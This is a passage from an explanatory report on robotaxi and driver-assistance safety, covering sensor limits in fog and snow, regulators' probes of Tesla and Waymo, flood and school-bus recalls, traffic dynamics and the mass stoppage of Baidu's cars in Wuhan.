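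Baidu has returned to parts of Wuhan but has not published the detailed cause of the failure or the changes it made, according to FintecDaily. Since August, its terms have listed network failures, lost communications and power cuts as known risks that passengers accept when they book a ride. The terms may affect who pays for a failure, but they don't protect the drivers behind a stopped car.

### A car that nobody aboard can drive

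On September 3, 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation the next day, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). The agency is examining whether the car complies with federal safety rules, not a particular crash. Tesla had certified the car's compliance itself, and NHTSA plans to audit the process and technical data Tesla used.

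A passenger in a car without controls cannot take over in an emergency, but a steering wheel would rarely help a passenger avoid the stalled truck. Passengers in a driverless car have no duty to watch the road, and they may be asleep, drunk or unable to drive. The previous section showed that even people whose job is to supervise often react too late. A passenger who grabbed the wheel in a panic could cause a crash that the AI would have avoided. Removing the wheel also makes responsibility clearer, because Tesla cannot blame a passenger for failing to steer or brake.

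The loss of manual controls matters more after the car has stopped. In Austin, a police officer drove a Waymo car out of an ambulance's way, and first responders in San Francisco also had to move cars during the power cut. They could not do this with a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, city officials and Waymo agree that companies rely too much on first responders to move their cars. But companies need a reliable alternative before they remove the controls.

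Tesla's remote driving could move a stranded Cybercab at low speed, but only with a working connection and a free operator. A disaster could leave the car with neither, and it would then stay in place until someone towed it or found another way to move it. Removing the steering wheel could therefore matter a great deal when a stopped car blocks an ambulance, even though it matters little in an emergency that lasts four seconds.

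## Weather, sensors and the limits of operation

Bad weather can impair the driving AI and its backup at the same time. Fog that hides a stalled truck from the car's cameras also hides it from the person in the driver's seat. Rain and snow lengthen the car's stopping distance, however early it detects the truck.

### What weather does to each sensor

A camera records the light that reaches it from the scene. Lidar emits pulses of infrared light and radar emits radio waves, and both measure distance from the echo. Many car lidars use a wavelength of about 0.9 micrometres, which is smaller than a fog droplet, so fog scatters their pulses much as it scatters visible light. Car radar waves are nearly 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical droplet, so they mostly pass through.

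Rain harms cameras largely by wetting the glass in front of them. In 2021 the American Automobile Association sprayed simulated rain onto the windscreens of cars with automatic emergency braking. The cars hit a stationary target in 17% of runs at 25 miles an hour and in 33% at 35. Lidar loses part of its signal in rain, and a wet road can reflect the pulses away from the car, so lane markings may vanish from the data. Rain affects radar less, but *The Impact of Adverse Weather Conditions on Autonomous Vehicles* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2019) calculated that severe rain could cut a radar's range by up to 45%, for example from 200 metres to 110.

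Fog follows a simple formula. Meteorologists define visibility, V, as the distance at which only 5% of an object's contrast remains. At a distance d, the remaining share is about:

Camera contrast = e^(−3d/V)

Lidar signal = e^(−6d/V), compared with clear air

Fog weakens light exponentially with distance, and the exponent is twice as large for lidar as for a camera because lidar's light crosses the fog in both directions. With visibility of 50 metres, an object 25 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast for the camera but returns only 5% of the usual lidar signal. At 50 metres, the contrast falls to 5% and the lidar signal to 0.25%. In fog chamber tests by Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2018), the range of lidars fell to about 25 metres once visibility was below 40 metres. Radar loses only a few per cent of its range in the same fog.

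Falling snow also scatters light, and lidar can record nearby flakes as a cloud of small objects, which the software has to filter out. When Jokela, Kutila and Pyykönen (2019) tested several lidars in fog and blowing snow, all of them performed worse, though in different ways. Radar penetrates dry snowfall well, but slush on its cover can block it. Snow on the ground narrows the road and buries lane markings, which the car's sensors then cannot detect.

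Glare mainly affects cameras. If low sun drives part of the image to its maximum brightness, software cannot recover the detail lost there. A single reduction in range cannot describe the effect, because a car directly below the sun may be undetectable while a sign off to one side is clear. Sunlight adds some background noise to lidar and barely affects radar.

Dust affects cameras and lidar much as fog does, but it can arrive in a second or two, when a truck runs onto a dirt shoulder or wind crosses a ploughed field. Lidar may register the front of the cloud as a solid object, and the car may brake for it. Most of the radar signal passes through the dust because its wavelength is far longer than the grains are wide.

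### When the sensors disagree

Combining sensor readings is easy when they differ only in a measured value. Suppose the camera estimates that the car in front is 70 metres away, give or take 10, and radar estimates 50 metres, give or take 1. A standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its error, so radar counts a hundred times as much as the camera and the combined estimate is 50.2 metres.

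It is harder when one sensor detects an object and another detects nothing. Suppose there is an obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 such stretches of road. The radar detects 90% of obstacles and gives a false alarm on 1% of empty stretches. The camera almost never gives a false alarm. In clear weather it misses 2% of obstacles, and in fog it misses 80%. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, and their errors are otherwise independent, the chance that the obstacle is real is:

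- about 1 in 560 in clear weather
- about 1 in 15 in fog

The car can reasonably carry on in clear weather but should slow down in fog. The readings are identical, so responding correctly depends on the software detecting when its camera is impaired.

Some fusion systems use the sensor data itself to decide how much weight to give each sensor. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues built a network that measures how much information each sensor's data contains and gives less weight to a sensor whose data has become nearly uniform, as a camera image does in thick fog. A fixed rule for combining sensors can be much worse. For example, Ford's emergency braking needed the camera and radar to agree with high confidence, so losing either one could prevent it from braking.

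### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. The most obvious argument for using only cameras is cost. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes Tesla's approach as a bet that cheaper cars will make very large robotaxi fleets affordable. If a camera-only car were safer than a human driver, even by a smaller margin than Waymo's cars, its low price might let it replace more human driving and prevent more deaths in total.

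Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also argued that extra sensors make a car less safe. In August 2025 he wrote that when lidar or radar readings conflict with those from the cameras, the car has no clear way to tell which are right, and that Tesla had switched off its radars for this reason. He has a point, since 14 of every 15 radar-only warnings in the fog example above are false. A car that braked hard for all of them would be unpleasant to ride in and might be hit from behind.

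But removing the radar only eliminates the disagreement between the sensors. When the camera detects nothing in the same fog, the chance of an obstacle is still about 1 in 1,250, so the car continues at full speed and will hit obstacles that the radar would have detected. Slowing down slightly for a doubtful warning does much less harm than braking hard or ignoring it.

The third argument is the amount of data Tesla collects. Tesla once posted that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. That is roughly as many as Waymo's cars have ever driven without a human driver. Most of Tesla's miles have a person driving, but they still expose the cameras to a huge variety of roads. This helps with recognising strange objects and predicting what other drivers will do. It helps much less with fog or glare, because training cannot teach a model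 to find a truck in an image that contains no trace of it.

Supporters of cameras often point out that people drive with their eyes alone. Vision is therefore enough to drive as well as people do, but people crash more in bad weather. Different kinds of sensor can compensate for each other even when their failures overlap, as the research detectors in Section 5 did at short range.

Musk seems to have accepted part of this. 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which retells an Electrek report, describes a private message in which he wrote that high-resolution radar with cameras would work better than cameras alone, but that no good enough radar existed. The article adds that he had overruled engineers who warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that such radars are now common. If this second-hand account is right, the case for cameras alone depended partly on which radars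 were on sale at the time.

### Stopping on a slippery road

Better sensors let a car start braking sooner, but friction determines how quickly it slows down after that. On a level road, the stopping distance is:

d = v × t + v² / (2 × m × g)

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time, m is the friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres an hour, or 31 miles an hour, the results are:

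| Reaction time | Dry road (m = 0.7) | Snow (m = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 21 m | 56 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 35 m | 70 m |

An AI that reacts a second faster than a person stops 14 metres shorter on either surface, but snow adds 35 metres for both. To stop within 21 metres on snow, the AI would have to slow to about 29 kilometres an hour. On snow, a person who reacts in 1.5 seconds and drives at 44 kilometres an hour stops in the same distance as the AI at 50, so the AI's quicker reaction makes up for only about 6 kilometres an hour of extra speed.

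The car also has to estimate how slippery the road is. It can estimate the friction under its tyres from wheel slip, but the next bend may be icier. The independent check in Section 5 needs this estimate too, because a friction coefficient of 0.2 allows only about half the braking assumed in its example.

### NHTSA's investigation of Teslas in poor visibility

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD can detect when its cameras are impaired. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024, covering four crashes and about 2.4 million cars. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then the case covered 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that caused an injury. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a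 case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek (2026).

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. To compensate, it developed software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records also included further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

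The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA the following June and started work on an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks the company may have under-reported them as a result.

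According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that a feature it calls direct photon-counting eliminates the degradation glare causes. The feature uses the camera's raw readings, which could well preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. It is less clear how it could recover detail from a part of the sensor that the sun has already saturated, and it would not let the camera see through fog.

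NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on July 2, 2026, contains 24 requests, including one for the distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would be the most useful figures in the file because they would show how much range the cameras lose. NHTSA also requested the miles driven in each mode, but not the miles driven in fog, so even complete answers would not give a crash rate for poor visibility. Without that rate, nine crashes are not enough to determine whether FSD is worse in fog than a person.

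In its letter, the agency also asks about the warnings. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In the experiments described in Section 6, drivers took 1.41 seconds longer to respond to a light than to a sound, and a car at 55 miles an hour covers about 114 feet in that time. Tesla may have had a reason for the change, such as drivers tiring of unnecessary alerts, and the agency has asked it to explain. The agency also asked what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, because such changes can also remove real alarms.

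Drivers may have misunderstood what the system could do. NHTSA quotes a Tesla post saying "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and a reply by Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether each statement is accurate. A supervising driver has to judge whether conditions suit the system, but one who believed either statement would have little reason to.

One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The contents are not public, and the title is not enough to infer Tesla's conclusions.

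Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the radar document, the individual crashes, the alerts and photon-counting. The public may learn little from the answers. At the earlier stage, Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version exists. The agency has not yet established a defect, and the case could end without a recall.

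### Snow, floods and storms

Driverless services can suspend driving in weather their cars cannot handle. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports that its cars already drove in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was extending the same testing to snow. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Denver on September 2, 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). A month later it began testing without a driver in downtown Detroit (Kast and Grainer, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, 2026). Both cities have snowy winters, so the coming months should provide much better evidence about snow than exists so far.

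Floods have caused Waymo more trouble. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Texas came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. The mistake was in the decision to continue, since the sensors had detected the water. Such decisions are hard because cameras and lidar can detect the water's surface but not its depth.

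Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles that could drive without a human driver. On the day of the incident, it had already used weather rules and map changes to bar them from higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. This was an interim measure, and when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had yet to supply the final remedy.

The interim measure failed a month later. On May 20, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in Atlanta and got stuck, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Carscoops reports that it stayed there for about an hour, until the water went down and a person could drive it away. Waymo said it prepares its cars using National Weather Service alerts, and that the rain in Atlanta had flooded the road before any alert went out.

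A forecast can keep cars away from most floods, but a sudden storm will always catch some of them on the road. Those cars need a separate rule, such as stopping or turning back whenever they cannot confirm that the water is shallow. This would cause some unnecessary detours around puddles.

Waymo then stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio. By May 25 the suspension covered six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). In November the company paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports.

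Suspending service prevents robotaxis from crashing in the storm. Some of their passengers will stay at home, but others will drive themselves or call a human driver. The suspension makes the roads safer overall only if the AI would have driven worse in that weather than the people who replace it, or if enough passengers cancel their trips. It also removes difficult miles from the company's crash record, which matters for the comparisons in Section 10.

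### How people drive in the same weather

Qiu and Nixon (2008) pooled earlier studies and found that crash rates rise by 71% in rain and 84% in snow. Eisenberg and Warner (2005) compared snowy days with dry ones across the United States and found 23% more crashes with injuries on snowy days but 7% fewer fatal ones, probably because people slow down. The first snowy day of the season was deadlier than later ones, which suggests that drivers have to relearn each year how much to slow down.

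An AI does not have to relearn this every winter, and it can follow the stopping-distance formula exactly if it has a good estimate of the friction. But showing that it drives better than people in snow will take a long time. Human drivers have about one police-recorded crash per 533,000 miles overall. If the rate is 84% higher in snow, that becomes one per 290,000 miles. A company running 200 cars in a snowy city, each driving 1,000 miles a week with a tenth of them in snow, would cover about a million snowy miles in a year. Human drivers would average between three and four recorded crashes over that distance. If the fleet had two, the difference would be too small to rule out chance.

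### Handing over control in fog

A supervised car that detects fog will usually ask the driver to take over. This helps if the problem is with the car. Mud on a camera doesn't block the driver's view, and the driver can deal with low sun by lowering a visor or moving their head.

In fog, a driver often sees no further than the cameras. Suppose both can detect a stationary truck at 50 metres, on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5. An AI that reacts in half a second can stop in time from 71 kilometres an hour. A driver who needs 2.14 seconds, the average takeover time for supervised systems, can stop in time only from 50 kilometres an hour. At 71, the driver would have to see the truck about 33 metres sooner than the AI to make up for the slower reaction. Handing over control at that speed therefore makes a collision more likely, unless the driver can see much further than the AI.

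The driver may also misjudge the speed, whereas the car measures it accurately. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998) found that people in a simulator drove faster in fog because they felt they were going more slowly. Pretto and colleagues (2012) used more realistic fog, which thickened with distance, and found the opposite.

It is better for the car to slow down first, to a speed at which it can stop within the distance its sensors still cover, and to warn the driver as it slows. The driver then has time to look up and decide whether to continue or leave the road. If the car has radar, it may detect the truck well before the driver can see it, and it should keep its emergency braking active after the handover. Stopping in the lane is a poor last resort because the drivers behind can't see far in the fog either.

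All of this depends on the car detecting the fog in time, and NHTSA doubts FSD's ability to do that. In a supervised Tesla, an attentive driver can notice the fog without an alert. Passengers in Tesla's Cybercabs could notice it too, but they have no brake pedal. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that there are about 1,000 Cybercabs.

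## Other road users, traffic flow and faults shared by a fleet

A driving AI can plan badly even in clear weather with perfect sensors, because the safest path depends on what other people are about to do, and those people are also trying to predict what the car will do.

### Two drivers at a merge

Suppose a driving AI is joining a highway from a 300-metre ramp at 25 metres per second (56 miles an hour), the same speed as the cars on the highway. The gap beside the ramp is 30 metres long. The AI's car is 5 metres long and needs 25 metres of clear road both in front and behind, so the gap is 25 metres too short. If the driver behind the gap slows by 3 metres per second, the gap will be long enough in a little over eight seconds, and the AI's car will take twelve seconds to reach the end of the ramp.

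Whether another driver slows down to let the car in depends partly on what the AI does. If the car signals and keeps pace with the gap, many drivers will make room. If it brakes to wait for a longer gap, the driver has no reason to slow down. An AI that brakes because it predicts the driver won't make room therefore makes its own prediction come true.

Simple planning software predicts everyone's path first and then looks for a route between them. Trautman and Krause (2010) showed that when a robot does this in a dense crowd, the predicted paths fill all the available space, no route appears safe, and the robot stops. Better predictions of each person's path don't solve the problem, because the software doesn't account for people making room for each other.

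The alternative is to predict how people would respond to each move the car might make, and choose accordingly. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner of this kind using a model of human driving learned from data. When it was rewarded for letting the human driver go first at a simulated intersection, the car edged backwards, which prompted the driver to go.

Such a planner is dangerous if the other driver is looking at a phone and doesn't respond. The AI therefore has to check that the other driver is responding as expected. In the merge example, a driver who has slowed by 3 metres per second opens the gap by 6 metres in two seconds. If the gap hasn't grown by then, the AI still has 250 metres of ramp to slow down.

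Drivers also differ in how willing they are to give way. Schwarting and colleagues (2019) estimated each driver's selfishness from their recent movements, and this reduced the error in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%. Safety rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety specify how much room a car must keep, but they don't predict whether another driver will make that room.

### How caution causes trouble

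If the AI waits at the end of the ramp, it has to join the highway from a standstill. Accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, it takes more than eight seconds to reach the speed of the traffic. In that time the car behind gains about 100 metres on it, so it needs a gap of about 130 metres instead of 55. In heavy traffic it may wait a long time, with a queue growing behind it.

Sudden caution can also cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles an hour) and the AI brakes because a pedestrian at the kerb might step out. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the AI brakes at 8, the driver needs a gap of 27 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 3, about 7 metres is enough. Slowing gently and early is much safer than braking hard for a danger that may not exist. Waymo's cars have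 nevertheless had fewer rear-end collisions than human-driven ones.

Pedestrians may also learn to exploit a cautious car. Millard-Ball (2018) analysed crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which people usually let cars go first because a driver might not stop. If they know that a driverless car will always stop, they can step out whenever they like. The cars would then be safe but very slow in busy city centres. This prediction is theoretical and depends on pedestrians trusting the cars to stop.

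### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away at 17 miles an hour. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road in front of it, coming out from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

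Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 miles an hour when it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so that collision would have had more than five times the energy.

The model represents a driver who is unimpaired and always looking at the danger. Waymo (2022) describes this driver as an ideal, and the standard is demanding in that no real person is always attentive. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's AI with the model driver in 16 simulated conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The AI prevented 12 of the collisions and removed 93% of the risk of serious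 injury, while the model driver prevented 10 and removed 84%.

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and responding to one, but they tested only the response. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that a careful driver would have slowed down before the girl was visible, because drivers should expect children to step out between cars when parents are dropping them off. He also told Axios, in *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

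A rough calculation supports him. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo car slowed from 17 miles an hour to about 6, so the square of its speed fell by about 253. At 15 miles an hour the square is only 225, so a car braking from that speed would have stopped before reaching her. The car had left a 15-mile-an-hour school zone about 40 feet earlier, and the limit where it hit her was 25. A human driver who had slowed to 12 miles an hour would probably also have stopped in time, despite reacting more slowly than the AI.

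The calculation assumes the slower car would have had the same distance in which to brake. It doesn't show that most people would have driven that slowly, and the Waymo car was already well below the limit. NHTSA asks in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the other children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. On this evidence, Waymo's AI reacted better than a person could have, but slowing down slightly beforehand would have helped the girl more than the quick reaction did.

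### Police, road crews and firefighters

Some people on the road have the authority to override normal traffic rules. A police officer can wave cars through a red light, and a road crew can close a lane that the car's map shows as open. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters broke the front window of a Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses.

Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice on one day in November 2026 over problems of this kind, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall was for a fault in responding to hand signals. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻) explains in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) that a car might stop for an officer and then set off again without permission. An officer who has stopped one line of cars often turns to face another, so the car has to stay stopped even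 when nobody is signalling to it. Waymo had corrected this fault before it filed the recall.

The other recall concerned a recurring problem with closed freeway lanes. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after several drove into closed freeway zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Rivers reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. Nobody was hurt.

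California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. Staying off freeways removes the danger to road crews there until Waymo has a lasting fix, but it also puts the cars on slower streets with more pedestrians.

### How traffic waves start

On a crowded highway, traffic can stop and start for no visible reason. One driver slows slightly. The next driver reacts late and has to slow a little more, and so does the one after that. Eventually someone stops, possibly a mile behind the driver who slowed first. Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) reproduced this with 22 cars on a circular track, where nothing blocked the road and the drivers tried to keep a steady speed.

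As an invented example, suppose each driver slows by 5% more than the driver ahead. A slowdown of 1 metre per second would grow to 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7 metres per second, after 20 cars. After 100 cars it would exceed 130 metres per second, so real traffic would stop long before the 100th car.

Now suppose every twentieth car halves the slowdown instead of amplifying it. After 100 cars, the slowdown is only about 3.2 metres per second. If every tenth car does this, the slowdown shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size. A few well-controlled cars can therefore smooth the traffic for the cars behind them.

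Stern and colleagues (2018) tested this on a 260-metre circular track in Arizona, with one controlled car among more than 20. Once a wave had formed, the controlled car stopped copying the car ahead and drove at close to the average speed of the traffic, letting the gap in front of it grow and shrink. The wave largely disappeared. In the best run, fuel use fell by about 40%, hard braking almost stopped, and about 14% more cars passed each hour. A trained human driver who kept a steady speed also reduced the waves, so the method does not require much intelligence.

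A real motorway has several lanes, and other drivers move into any gap that a controlled car leaves. The CIRCLES group, a collaboration of American universities, tried the method on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022, using 100 cars with modified cruise control and people at the wheel. A central program used live traffic data to send each car a target speed, and software in the car adjusted that speed to nearby vehicles. Jang and colleagues, who trained some of the controllers, later estimated energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars.

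That is weaker evidence than the circular-track result, because traffic on an open road changes from minute to minute and the energy figures come from a model. Neither experiment measured crashes. Less hard braking should mean fewer rear-end collisions, but nobody has shown how many fewer.

### Simulated traffic with human and AI drivers

Simulations can test larger shares of AI drivers than any road has today. In simulations by Wu and colleagues (2021), trained controllers raised average speeds by up to 57% when they drove only 4% to 7% of the vehicles. The largest gains came on simple roads, such as a single-lane ring.

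Jayawardana and colleagues (2025) simulated about 6,000 intersections with traffic lights in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The controlled cars adjusted their speed to avoid unnecessary stops. Carbon emissions at the intersections fell by 11% to 22% when every car did this, and by between a quarter and half of that amount when a tenth of the cars did. The human-driven cars behind the controlled ones also slowed down smoothly.

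Automation doesn't bring these benefits by itself. Gunter and colleagues (2020) tested the adaptive cruise control of seven 2018 car models and found that all seven amplified the slowdowns of the car ahead. A road full of such cars could have worse stop-and-go waves than one full of attentive human drivers. A company that optimises each trip separately has little reason to correct this, because the delay falls on the drivers behind.

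### What cars gain and risk by communicating

If cars could exchange messages by radio, they wouldn't have to infer everything from each other's movements. Suppose five cars are travelling in a line at 25 metres per second, and each driver reacts 1.5 seconds after the car directly ahead brakes. The fifth driver starts braking six seconds after the first and travels 150 metres in that time. A radio message could reach all of them in about a tenth of a second. It could also warn a car about the stalled truck before the car's own sensors could detect the truck.

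Communication between cars could also increase road capacity. Shladover, Su and Lu (2012) simulated a highway on which cars kept the gaps that ordinary drivers had chosen in a road test. Cruise control that relied only on the car's own sensors barely changed lane capacity. When every car also received the movements of the car ahead by radio, capacity nearly doubled.

The benefit comes slowly, because both cars need a radio. If 10% of cars have one, two cars that meet can communicate only 1% of the time, rising to 25% of the time if half of cars have one. NHTSA estimated in 2014 that two warning systems of this kind could prevent up to 592,000 crashes a year if all vehicles had them. It proposed requiring the radios but withdrew the proposal in 2023.

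Messages can also be false. A digital signature can prove that a message came from an approved radio, but not that the road ahead is blocked. A hacked car, or one with a faulty sensor, could send correctly signed warnings about obstacles that don't exist. A sensible precaution is to let messages make a car more careful but never let them make it less careful. A warning about a truck could then make the AI slow down, but a message that the road was clear could not switch off its emergency braking. False warnings could still slow the traffic. Cars that rely on radio to follow closely also all need longer gaps at the same moment if the signal fails.

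### Why the worst day matters

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. Ice or a public holiday can cause many crashes on the same day, but one driver's lapse in Ohio doesn't cause another in Texas. Cars that share software can all fail at once if they encounter the same trigger.

Two hypothetical fleets each have 10,000 cars and average one stranded car per day over a year. In the first fleet, breakdowns are independent, and the worst day of the year typically has about five. In the second, nothing goes wrong for 364 days, and then 365 cars stop at once. If ten crews each need half an hour to clear a car, they can clear the five cars in half an hour but need more than 18 hours to clear the 365.

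Even a slight tendency to fail together has a large effect. If each of N cars fails on a given day with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two cars, then:

Variance in daily failures = N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If each of 10,000 cars has a daily failure probability p of 1 in 10,000 and failures are independent, the number of failures per day has a standard deviation of about 1. If the correlation r between any two cars' failures is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 10. Someone who watched a few of these cars for a month would be unlikely to notice the correlation, but the city's emergency services would notice it on a day when many cars failed at once.

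### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in traffic in Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). The technology site 凤凰网科技 reported 80 to 100 stopped cars, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists at least 100. The stopped cars blocked main roads, including two ring roads, and several human drivers who could not avoid a stopped car hit it or the vehicle ahead of them. Police reported no injuries.

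The cars had reportedly lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their safe stop. Stopping may be a reasonable response to a lost connection for one car on a quiet street. But when the platform fails, every car stops at once, including those on elevated roads, where the safeguard creates a hazard for the fast traffic behind them.

Help for the passengers also failed in many cases. One passenger told Chinese media that the screen showed that staff would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent and got out through a door that opened normally, FintecDaily reports. Another said that the system repeatedly cut off emergency calls and that it took more than 20 attempts to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技. One person was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic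 police arrived.

The emergency line may have depended on the same platform as the cars, or calls may have overwhelmed the staff, as requests did in the San Francisco power cut. Either way, the passengers lost most of their backup when they lost the driving AI. In the first section's formula, some of them probably had a chance close to 1 that the backup would fail, given that the AI had failed.

The stoppage also affected people far from Wuhan. China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and restored them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Baidu's service returned to three of Wuhan's districts in August, after four months.

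### The school buses and the software fix

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of how a software change meant to improve its cars' driving led to errors around school buses. The software already had a feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the AI predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

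NHTSA describes one car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and along its side, passing close to students who were getting off. All 3,067 cars had the fault, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to it but no collisions.

The software was in most of the fleet by mid-September, and the first known incident happened on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix in stages between November 5 and 17. On December 2, the company decided to issue a formal recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools in the meantime, but it declined because it considered the fix sufficient.

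On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether an earlier recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the school bus violations NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA noted at the time of the recall that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations before Waymo filed it, and according to the NTSB, the district reported at least two more in January 2026. Schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to the same post.

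Without that number and the dates, outsiders can't tell how much the fix helped. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 15 afterwards. If the 15 were spread over 30 school weeks, the weekly rate fell by more than half. If they all happened in the roughly 12 school weeks before March, the rate rose slightly. Either result would mean the fix was incomplete, since a car that reliably stays stopped would have almost no such incidents.

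At least one later incident had a different cause. On January 12, a car in Austin stopped correctly and passed the bus only after a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. A fix to the car's predictions could not have prevented that. Several shared faults may cause the same dangerous behaviour, so fixing one may not stop it.

Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman believes the cars are perhaps ten times worse. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses, and five did so in the January incident alone. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered.

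### Attacks and faulty updates

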